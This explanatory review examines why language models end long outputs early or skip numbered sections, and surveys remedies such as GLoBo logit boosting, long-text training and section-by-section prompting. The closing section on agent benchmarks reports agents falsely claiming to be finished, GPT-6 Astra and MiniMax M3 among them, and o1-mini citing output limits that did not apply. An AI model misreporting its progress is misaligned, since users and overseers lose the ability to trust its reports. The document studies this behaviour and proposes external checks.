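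But some models wrote less as requests grew, whereas a learned ceiling should make output level off. GPT-4o mini averaged 5,526 words when asked for 50 chapters and 959 when asked for 100. Bai and colleagues found a similar decline on requests beyond 10,000 words in their own test of eight models, and they attribute it to refusals. Refusals can't fully explain GPT-4o mini's decline, because it wrote seven chapters of the novel.

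The maximum length of a model's output also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B's continuous novels were more than 50 times as long as its 100-chapter ones, even though both prompts asked for 20,000 words. A single limit on reply length can't explain both results.

A model may learn how long replies to each kind of request usually are, rather than a single maximum length. Few people have written a complete 100-chapter novel as a chat reply, so training examples that begin with such a request may mostly continue with an outline or a few opening chapters. A request for 50 chapters might resemble those examples less closely. This would explain the sudden drops and the differences between tasks, but it is speculation. Testing it would require tallying how replies in a real training set handle requests for many sections.

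The length of training examples could also contribute to skipping. A model that has learned to write short replies and to finish stories might jump from Chapter 10 to Chapter 40, the last chapter, because this ends the story without the length of the chapters in between. The experiment by Bai and colleagues doesn't test this, because its requests had no numbered sections.

### How learning to end affects the rest of the text

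A model has to learn when to produce the end token, and learning this may affect more than when it stops. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared neural networks that learned to predict an end token after each training example with networks that never did. The second kind can't stop on their own, so the researchers made both kinds continue to exactly the correct length in the tests.

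The networks that had never learned to stop did much better than those that had on sequences longer than the ones in training. In a task that required closing a series of brackets, they performed well on sequences ten times longer. On SCAN, which tests translating short commands into sequences of actions, they had a 40% advantage on longer sequences.

Early stopping can't explain the gap, since every network wrote the correct number of tokens. Newman and colleagues looked at the networks' hidden states, the numbers a network computes at each step and uses to choose the next token. In networks that had learned to end, the hidden states were arranged by position in the sequence even where the task didn't require it. Once the end token had become the most likely choice, the states could also get stuck in a cluster, which they call a "length attractor".

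If large language models behave similarly, blocking the end token would make a text longer without making the added text good. The hidden state might stay in the region that normally follows a finished reply. This could be one cause of repetition loops, though nobody seems to have tested the connection in the models discussed here.

The tasks were artificial and each set the correct output length, whereas a chat model learns from replies of many lengths and is given the requested length in the prompt. A model that stopped based on position alone would stop at about the same place whatever the target, so position alone can't explain why GPT-4o mini stopped so much earlier when the target was 100.

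Zhang and colleagues varied only the requested length in a prompt and measured the score and probability that large language models gave to the end token. For Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both values fell as the requested length increased, up to 2,048 words.

For very long requests beyond that range, the end token's score or probability changed abnormally in all the models shown, often moving in the opposite direction. Asking for more text could then make a model more likely to stop immediately, which would have to happen to produce GPT-4o mini's results.

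Two other models showed the expected pattern less consistently. Llama 3.1 8B showed it only in the end token's probability, and Qwen2.5-7B mainly in the token's score. The softmax computes each token's probability from the scores of all tokens, so the end token's score can fall without its probability falling if the other scores fall too. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show why the pattern reverses.

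### Translation models that favour an empty output

Machine translation researchers knew about early stopping before today's chatbots appeared. In a review of that work, He and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Koehn and Knowles that documented premature stopping on long sentences, and a 2019 study by Stahlberg and Byrne that found a translation model could give its best overall score to an empty translation.

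This result follows from how such models score a text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which is at most 1. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 70%. Its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If the end token has a probability of 0.1% at the first step, the empty translation scores higher, even though the good translation's first token has a probability of 70%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any long text.

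The problem matters most for translation systems that search for the text with the highest total probability. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial translations at once and ranks them by total probability. A more thorough search can give a worse result because it is more likely to find very short translations.

Chat models usually choose one token at a time instead of searching like this. In the example above, sampling would return an empty reply about once in a thousand attempts, and greedy decoding never would. The finding therefore can't explain why a chat model stops after seven chapters, but it does show that a model can rank next words correctly and still be badly wrong about length.

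According to He and colleagues, another translation study, Provilkov and Malinin (2021), traced part of the problem to the lengths of the examples in the training data. This explanation fits the newer evidence better, since Bai and colleagues later found something similar in a chat model.

### Losing count of the words

A model might also stop early because it misjudges how much it has written. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report their word counts, most gave a number closer to the requested length than their actual count was. The models that reported more accurate counts, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the best at keeping to the requested length.

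In a second experiment, models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most spaced the markers fairly evenly when the requested text was short. In longer texts, some spaced them unevenly, and Qwen2.5-7B left gaps of 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept the gaps close to 100 words throughout.

Counting words is difficult for a model even when it works through the text sentence by sentence. In the hidden reasoning that Zhang and colleagues print for a 1,024-word story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine. Small errors add up over a long text, although the finished story was only 64 words too long.

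The direction of the errors is a problem for this explanation, because a model that underestimates how much it has written should write too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini both consistently underestimated their own lengths, and both overshot by about 50% when asked for exactly 1,024 English words. But when asked for 8,192 words, Gemini fell 17% short and o1-mini fell 85% short. Refusals explain part of o1-mini's shortfall, but underestimating its length does not explain any of it.

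A count that the model reports at the end may also have little connection to why it stopped. The model writes the number after finishing the text, and a number near the requested one is an easy guess. A low count could therefore be another effect of whatever made the text short.

Miscounting words may help explain why sections come out too short, but it's a poor explanation for why a model stops at the seventh of a hundred numbered chapters. A model that has just written "Chapter 7" can read that number in its own output and the target of 100 in the prompt, so it doesn't need to estimate its progress.

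### How to read the attention traces

He and colleagues looked for causes inside the model by tracking its attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier tokens when choosing the next one. At every step, each part of the mechanism, called a head, gives each earlier token a weight. Each head's weights add up to 1, and a higher weight gives a token more influence on that head's output.

They first marked the prompt tokens that state a requirement, such as the number of sections. For each new token, they then averaged the weights on those marked tokens over all the heads in a layer and over all the layers:

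ᾱ(t) = (1/L) · Σₗ (1/|C|) · Σⱼ aⱼ(l, t)

Here t is the step, L is the number of layers, C is the set of marked tokens and |C| is the number of tokens in that set. The weight on marked token j in layer l, averaged over that layer's heads, is aⱼ(l, t). The result is one number for each token the model writes. These numbers form the attention trace when plotted over a whole reply.

In a normal reply, the trace has a peak at the start of each section. He and colleagues describe two departures from this pattern, both in requests for 40 sections:

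- Qwen2.5-3B produced regular peaks for about 1,500 tokens. The trace then dropped to almost zero, which they call attention collapse, and the model repeated itself.
- Qwen2.5-7B also began with regular peaks. Around token 750 there was an unusually large one, and immediately afterwards the model jumped to the last section. They call this attention instability.

Another trace covers a Qwen2.5-7B run, apparently the story about Evelyn, that ended after three sections and 313 tokens. The peaks in the trace shrank from one section to the next.

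He et al. conclude that measurable changes in attention come before the failures. In the main text, they describe the traces as "diagnostic, correlational evidence rather than a complete causal proof" and list other possible causes, including the lengths of training examples. They are less careful in their notes on the individual failures, where they call declining attention the root cause. The cautious version is right, because each pattern has an alternative explanation.

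The attention peaks may only reflect the writing of headings. To write a heading, a model needs the format and perhaps the number of sections from the prompt, so its attention to those tokens should rise. A model stuck in a loop writes no new headings, so its peaks would disappear, and the collapse would be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The researchers' own method for longer output is consistent with this, because a strong peak appears each time it pushes the model to write the next heading. They did not test whether changing the attention would change the headings.

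The large peak at token 750 may simply reflect the model copying a chapter number from the prompt. To write "Chapter 8" after Chapter 7, a model only has to add one to the last number. To write "Chapter 40", it probably has to copy 40 from the prompt, which requires strong attention to that token just before writing the number. The peak could therefore show how the model jumped ahead without showing why.

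Some decline is also inevitable because each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each token on average. The story prompt has roughly 100 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, each would get 1% at the start and 0.24% after 313 more tokens. Real attention is far from even, but a trace can fall by this much without anything going wrong.

The published traces of unmodified models come from three runs of two small models. A warning sign is useful only if it is rare in successful runs, and He and colleagues don't report how often complete replies contain a large peak or a falling trace. Averaging over all heads could also hide the few that track the section number.

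As further internal evidence, they measure how far the model's hidden states drift from those at token 100. A similarity of 1 means no change.

| Token | Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B | With their method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

He and colleagues write that this drift perfectly explains why the unmodified model fails at long texts, but the model usually stops before its drift differs much from the modified version's. With a target of 100 chapters, its stories averaged 445 words, or about 600 tokens. The two versions had drifted almost equally at 500 tokens, and the unmodified one had drifted slightly less at 1,000. Large differences appear only after several thousand tokens, a length most of its stories never reached. Drift therefore can't explain a stop at token 600, though it may be relevant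 to texts that break down late, such as those that fall into repetition loops.

### A full context window

He and colleagues also give a more specific reason for premature termination. They say that when the context window overflows, the prompt drops out of it and the model goes back to behaving like a general assistant. If that happened, the model would have no record of how many sections it had to write, which could explain a closing line such as "I hope these sections are helpful".

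The run that ended after 313 tokens shows that running out of context can't be the usual cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The prompt and the text together came to around 410 tokens, about 0.3% of that. Even a window of only 4,096 tokens would have been 90% empty.

The other early stops are similar. GPT-4o mini also has a window of 128,000 tokens, and its seven chapters filled about 1% of it. Most of the replies that failed at high targets were short, though overflow could matter for the longest requests, especially with models such as Mistral 7B, whose 32,000-token window is too small for a text of 100,000 words.

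The model may have switched roles and invented a user message in the story about Evelyn for a simpler reason. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user's turn follows a few paragraphs from the assistant. After writing a few paragraphs, a model may therefore assign some probability to a new user turn, even with the whole prompt still in its context. The cause would again be the training data, and the trace isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from He and colleagues' explanation.

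### Rewards for short replies and signs that space is running out

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scoring favoured short replies, perhaps to save money or avoid padding, the model could learn to stop early.

Training can encourage early stopping even when scores don't penalise length. A judge that ignores length can give a high score to a story that stops after two of the 100 requested chapters, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories. If a model were trained on such scores, writing the remaining chapters would add little to its score.

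Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect could depend on the range of lengths. They had GPT-4o grade texts from 20 models, and for 10 of the models the correlation between length and quality was above 0.6. The requests started at 16 words, and for 11 models average quality peaked at requests of around 512 or 1,024 words and then fell slightly. Training on such grades might therefore encourage a model to write 1,000 words instead of 16, but not 8,000 instead of 1,000. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues only used the grades to compare models.

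They suspect that training also explains the high refusal rates of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Both models could write long texts, so they may have learned to decline long requests, possibly as a side effect of safety training. But Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in base models, which have had no safety training, so refusals must have other sources as well. Base models may have learned to refuse from raw training text that contained refusals by earlier chatbots.

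A model may also wrap up early because something in its context suggests that space is running out, such as a token budget displayed by the software or a very long conversation. It might then summarise the remaining sections or jump to the last one so that the text has an ending.

Some models write about limits, as o1-mini did when asked for 8,192 words, a length well within its documented output limit. Such statements are weak evidence about the cause, because a model can learn excuses from its training data. The early stops in VOLTBench are also hard to explain this way, since they happened in new conversations with nearly all of the context window free. This explanation is more plausible when a model starts a long document after hours of other work have filled most of its context window. Neither He and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested that situation.

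### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would change the requested length and keep everything else the same, including the text already written. A tester could attach the first ten days of a good diary to prompts that ask for 20, 40, 100 and 500 days. With an open model, the tester can read the next-token probabilities directly instead of sampling replies.

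The probability of the end token after day 10 would measure the risk of stopping there. If it were the same for all four targets, the risk would depend on the text and its length, as in simple compounding or a habit based on position. If it rose with the target, the number in the prompt would be the cause. Skipping could be tested in the same way, by checking whether the probability of the next heading shifts from "Day 11" to the last day as the target grows.

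The other explanations need different changes.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned total length | Ask for 8,000 words as 20, 40 or 160 sections | The model stops after about the same number of words each time |
| A learned number of sections | Train copies of one model on texts of equal length with few or many headings | The copy trained on many headings writes more sections |
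| Miscounted words | Insert the true word count after every section | Sections and whole texts come closer to the requested length |
| Loss of attention | Raise the weights on the prompt's requirements partway through, without forcing headings | Fewer early stops than in unchanged runs |
| Context overflow | Put long, unrelated text before the request | Failures appear only when the window is nearly full |
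| Rewards for short replies | Compare versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning | The later version stops earlier |
| Signs that space is running out | State a remaining budget of 15,000 or 100,000 tokens, with the real limit unchanged | The model stops earlier with the smaller figure |

The 40-day diary needs only about 11,000 tokens, so it fits within either budget in the last row. A model that followed the request and used the budget figure sensibly would write the same diary in both cases.

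The attention experiment needs a control because any change to the attention weights might prevent the model from stopping at a particular point. The tester should also raise the weights on an equal number of unrelated prompt tokens. If both changes prevented the stop equally well, attention to the requirements would not be the reason.

Outside researchers can't alter the attention or training of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but they can still vary the number of sections, the unrelated text and the stated budget in the prompt. They can't see the end token's probability, so they would have to estimate the risk of stopping from repeated runs.

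## What makes models deliver more of the sections

The most direct way to keep a model from stopping early is to block the token that ends its output. Software that runs an open model can do this by changing the token scores before it picks the next token. Developers can also train a model on longer texts, or a program can request the sections one at a time. All three approaches produce more text, but some of the published gains are smaller than they look, and the extra text can be repetitive.

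### Forcing the next heading

He and colleagues take the first approach with GLoBo, short for "Stable Generation via Logits Boosting". GLoBo leaves the model unchanged and edits its logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, while the model writes. It keeps one counter for the current section and another for the number of tokens in it.

For Jeff's 40-day diary, it would work like this:

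1. Until the section counter reaches 40, GLoBo sets the end token's score to minus infinity, so its probability is zero. It does the same to the tokens of closing phrases such as "I hope these".
2. When day 10 reaches the requested length, GLoBo starts waiting for a full stop or a line break.
3. At the first such pause, it adds a large number, β, to the scores of the tokens in the next heading.
4. If no pause comes within a grace period, for example 100 tokens, it adds β anyway, even in the middle of a sentence.
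5. Once the model writes a heading token, the section counter goes up by one and the token counter returns to zero.

At temperature 1, adding β to the score of a token with probability p changes that probability to:

p′ = p · e^β / (1 − p + p · e^β)

If β were 10, for example, a heading's probability would rise from 0.1% to about 96%. The model still writes all the text between the headings.

The published formula for banning closing phrases blocks single tokens at every step, so a ban on "I hope these" would also block the word "I" throughout Jeff's diary. The software presumably checks for the whole phrase instead.

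In the story task, GLoBo greatly increased the number of chapters from Qwen2.5-7B at the higher targets.

| Chapters requested | Qwen2.5-7B | With GLoBo | Share delivered with GLoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.3 | 45 | 90% |
| 100 | 10.3 | 88 | 88% |
| 200 | 8.3 | 147 | 74% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 327 | 65% |

No unmodified model averaged more than 45 chapters at any of the three higher targets. The table leaves out the 20-chapter target, where GLoBo's published section figures are identical to LongWriter-8B's.

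These counts partly measure the method, because GLoBo forces headings and the test counts headings. The word counts are better evidence. With GLoBo, the 100-chapter stories averaged 15,651 words, or about 178 per chapter, compared with 43 per chapter without it and the 200 the prompt asked for. At a target of 50 chapters, GLoBo added fewer than two chapters on average, but the stories grew from 1,367 words to 8,056.

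GLoBo delivered 88 chapters instead of 100, which is odd because the published rules prevent the model from ending its reply before the last section. Some runs may have reached a cap on length. The section counter could also get ahead of the real count, because it goes up whenever the model writes a heading token such as "Chapter", even if the wrong number follows.

### The advertised gains

He et al. write that GLoBo makes the base model's output 148% longer and cuts its length volatility by 69%. But both figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B, and the base model that GLoBo modifies is Qwen2.5-7B.

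| 100 sections | Qwen2.5-7B | With GLoBo | LongWriter-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the story | 445 | 15,651 | 6,320 |
| Length variation coefficient | 17.0% | 14.0% | 45.4% |
| Mean length accuracy | 2.2% | 78.3% | 31.6% |
| Story quality, graded by a model | 86.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Working functions | 99.8% | 100% | 32.6% |

The stories are 35 times as long as those from the real base model, but the length variation coefficient is only about 18% lower. The advertised figures therefore understate the gain in length and overstate the gain in stability.

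The same choice of comparison makes the quality results look better. He and colleagues report a 30% improvement in story quality over LongWriter-8B, but the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B has the same grade as GLoBo. Keeping that grade over a much longer text is still a good result. For functions, the base model already scored 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement.

Some of the best evidence for GLoBo comes from three people who rated 100 long texts without knowing which model had written each one. GLoBo raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a ten-point scale from 7.4 to 8.6 for fluency, from 7.0 to 8.2 for coherence and from 5.2 to 8.4 for following the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher for coherence, at 8.7.

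GLoBo also cut the base model's rate of repeated three-word sequences from 69% to 4%. This matters because experiments by Newman and colleagues suggest that blocking the end token could leave a model unable to write anything sensible. Forced headings may help by interrupting a loop before it fills the rest of the reply, although the model could fall back into it in the next section.

On the same model, four other decoding methods reached only 22 to 28 chapters out of 100. The best of them enforces limits on output length. GLoBo also improved the length accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Qwen2.5-14B by 26 to 30 percentage points. For the first two models, the size of the gain is unclear because the figures without GLoBo conflict with the main results.

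GLoBo adds little computation per token. On one graphics processor, it slowed Qwen2.5-7B from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second. At those speeds, an average 100-chapter story takes about 19 minutes with GLoBo and half a minute without it, mostly because GLoBo makes the story longer.

A version of GLoBo for texts without headings blocks the end token until the text reaches the requested length. It also encourages a pause at regular checkpoints, usually 300 to 500 tokens apart. For the continuous 20,000-word novel, where Qwen2.5-7B's texts were too long on average, it reduced the average from 24,068 words to 19,406 and the standard deviation from 7,300 to 2,346.

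GLoBo has to change the scores at every step, so it suits open models. Users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can't apply it themselves. GLoBo also requires the number of sections and the format of the headings in advance.

### Training on longer texts

Training can make a model less likely to stop early. Bai and colleagues' experiment, which removed long replies from the training data, suggests that adding long replies should help. For their LongWriter models, they made 6,000 examples with replies of 2,000 to 32,000 words and mixed them with ordinary chat examples.

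Results from He and colleagues allow a rough test of this training, because LongWriter-8B and Llama 3.1 8B share the same underlying model.

| 100 sections | Llama 3.1 8B | LongWriter-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story chapters | 4.3 | 45.0 |
| Words in the story | 350 | 6,320 |
| Length variation coefficient | 26.5% | 45.4% |
| Story quality, graded by a model | 82.0% | 66.7% |
| Working functions | 92.4% | 32.6% |

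LongWriter-8B wrote ten times as many chapters as Llama, but its stories got worse grades and it produced about a third as many working functions. Training on long examples may not explain the whole difference. He and colleagues tested the version of Llama that its developer had tuned for chat, whereas Bai and colleagues built LongWriter-8B from the untuned version and did all the instruction tuning themselves. Still, a model trained to write long prose can evidently be a poor choice for writing a long library of functions.

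The training also made the length less predictable. In the most volatile runs, He and colleagues mostly found early stops and repetition loops rather than different ways of telling a story. They also attribute LongWriter-8B's low score on functions to repeated tokens.

Further training on preferences can improve both length and quality. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. On LongBench-Write's requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, DPO raised LongWriter-9B's length score from 80.3 to 90.3 and its quality score from 77.3 to 81.6. These requests specify a word count, so the scores don't show whether DPO also reduces skipped sections.

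*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains a model with reinforcement learning instead of long example replies. The model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, plans before it writes, and separate reward models score its text for length, writing quality and structure. It outperformed much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on WritingBench and a second writing test. Rewarding length could encourage padding with repeated text unless the quality reward penalises it. Both tests grade the writing but don't count numbered sections.

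He and colleagues also review two other training methods from 2025, Hansel and LongDPO. Hansel inserts hidden tokens at intervals to help the model keep track of the remaining length, which would help most if models stop early because they miscount. LongDPO compares alternative steps within a long text, so the model gets feedback on parts of the text as well as the whole.

Decoding and training can lead to similar gains. On WritingBench, GLoBo raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 7.43 to 8.43 out of ten. A version of the same model trained on selected writing examples scored 8.49.

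### Asking for one section at a time

A program can also build a long text from short replies. Bai and colleagues used this approach, which they call AgentWrite, to produce LongWriter's training examples. GPT-4o first wrote a plan that gave each paragraph a main point and a word count. The program then prompted it for one paragraph at a time, including the plan and the text so far in each prompt. GPT-4o could produce texts of about 20,000 words this way, around ten times the length of its single replies.

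For the diary, the program would make 40 requests for 200 words each. After the model finishes day 10, the program requests day 11, so the model can't skip to day 40. If a request results in a refusal or an empty reply, the program can detect that and try again. The output limit applies to each section separately, so even a 500-section text is possible.

The cost is that the model reads the earlier sections again for each new one. If each of N sections has s tokens, the earlier sections add up to this much input over all the requests:

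total input = s · N · (N − 1) / 2

At 275 tokens per section including the heading, the diary needs about 215,000 tokens of input for 11,000 tokens of output. The input grows to 1.4 million tokens for a text of 100 sections and 34 million for one of 500. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed.

Leaving out the earlier sections would save most of this input, but the text became less coherent when Bai and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o write the paragraphs in parallel. Even with the earlier text in the prompt, the model sometimes restated previous paragraphs or added unnecessary summaries. This is a risk of the method because the model treats each request as a separate piece of writing that needs an ending.

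*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than LongGenBench, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of writing from a plan. The researchers collected 166 research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts, with an average length of about 2,600 to 4,800 words depending on the type. Qwen2.5-72B summarised each section in four or five sentences, and these summaries became the plan. Other models then had to write the document from the plan, section by section.

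When the models wrote everything in a single reply, they followed length instructions much less closely once the request passed 1,000 words. When they wrote one section at a time, most came close to the requested length. The length score, out of 100, is the average share of the requested length that each section reached, with no penalty for writing too much. On the research papers, GPT-4o scored 93 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 94. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 75, so very small models can still write sections that are too short.

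Many of the models scored lowest on redundancy, which was graded by a language model. GPT-4o scored 66 on the research papers, its lowest score across the eight criteria, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 60. Wu and colleagues explain that models tend to treat each section as independent and so repeat content. Text written in a single reply can be repetitive too, so these scores don't show how much of the redundancy comes from splitting the task. The plans came from finished human documents, so they are probably better than plans a model would write from a short prompt.

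### Whether a better outline helps

More elaborate planning doesn't clearly produce better writing. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven methods, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three had no outline, and the simplest of these made a single call to the model. The other four planned first, for example by listing story events or dividing the plot into five acts.

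The table shows the results for whole books. Each figure is an average over three texts. The two quality scores are both on a ten-point scale but use different criteria.

| Method | Model calls | Length in characters | HANNA score | WriteJudge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no outline | 1 | 10,630 | 6.22 | 6.67 |
| CogWriter | 2 | 12,449 | 5.22 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 1 or more | 19,896 | 5.78 | 6.33 |
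| StoryWriter | 3 to 5 | 28,307 | 5.50 | 6.50 |
| SuperWriter | 4 to 5 | 19,835 | 5.89 | 6.56 |

All four outline methods produced longer texts than the single call, but none scored higher on quality. SuperWriter, which sets a word count for each paragraph, did better on single chapters, where it had the highest HANNA score of the seven methods. The length of its texts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16,516 characters for whole books.

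StoryWriter's WriteJudge score fell from 6.61 for single chapters to 5.44 when it had to write a book chapter by chapter. Song suggests that StoryWriter plans the events within each chapter well, but at the expense of coherence between chapters. The drop could also be chance, since each average covers three texts and the standard deviations are around two points.

The study is too small to show which method is best. The same model wrote and graded the texts, and some methods ran without important parts, such as SuperWriter's revision stage. Each method also worked from an existing text instead of a user's request. CogWriter's outlines scored well above those of the single call in one table but lower in another.

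Song doesn't count delivered sections but cites a result that comes closer. According to the original CogWriter paper, single-call generation completed only 46% of the sections on LongGenBench, the benchmark with the gym on floor 34. LongWriter-8B has the same completion rate on the benchmark's shorter tasks, so the figure may describe one weak model rather than single calls in general. With planning, Qwen2.5-14B followed the planted instructions better than GPT-4o.

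For numbered sections, these methods probably help mainly because a program requests every section, not because the outline is detailed. A plain list of 40 days is enough for the program to request them all, though a better outline might still help the story make sense.

### When an agent decides that it has finished

The guarantee holds only if a fixed program controls the requests. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result before choosing the next. An agent that writes the diary into a file also decides when the diary is finished, so it could stop after day 10, just as a single reply can.

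Agents often stop too soon in tests, although these tests use tasks such as repairing software or analysing data rather than writing numbered sections. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in July 2026, tested 17 models on 46 tasks with a time limit of 90 minutes. Each task has several graded parts, so a run can earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. A run counted as solved if it scored at least 0.95.

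Most failures were timeouts, which resemble replies cut off at the output limit. Li and colleagues classified 660 unsolved runs. In 518 of them, the agent was still working when time ran out, and in 124 it ended the run itself. The rest were technical errors. The count of unsolved runs seems incomplete, because 17 models on 46 tasks make 782 runs and only 50 were solved, which leaves 732 unsolved.

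The 124 early exits, 19% of the classified failures, most closely match premature termination. In 14 of them the agent had scored at least 0.75, so it had done most of the work. Seven models stopped working on a long legal task with scores of 0.80 to 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Other agents stopped much earlier, such as Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, which averaged 0.11 in its early exits.

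Li and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate how much they have finished and check their work too little. This explanation best fits the 14 nearly complete runs. An agent that stops at 0.11 may have given up, which would need a different remedy. *The Tool Decathlon*, a benchmark of office and technical tasks by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), also suggests, without measuring it, that agents may end tasks too early.

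A follow-up, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), added an external check. When an agent said it was finished, software checked the work and resumed the run if the work failed the check. The paper tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with three hours for each task. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 32. The tasks, models and time limits differ from those in the first version, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much the check helped.

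Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, often claimed to be finished when it was not. Its first claim came after a median of 7 minutes, but its median time to a solution was 24 minutes, so many of its successful runs probably included an earlier false claim. Without the check, those runs could have ended as failures. In runs it never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to be finished 24 times on average, and MiniMax M3 did so 58 times.

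Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. That share is high partly because only 192 of the 1,145 runs passed. If every agent had made exactly one claim per run, 83% of the claims would still have come from failed runs. Unsolved runs also last longer, which leaves more time for repeated claims.

A numbered document is much easier to check than most of these tasks. A program can list the headings in the agent's file, count the words under each and tell the agent which days are missing. It can repeat this until the diary is complete or the budget runs out. The agent would still decide what to write, but it could no longer end the job just by saying it had finished.

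If the budget runs out first, the program can give the user the list of missing days, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention them in its final message.
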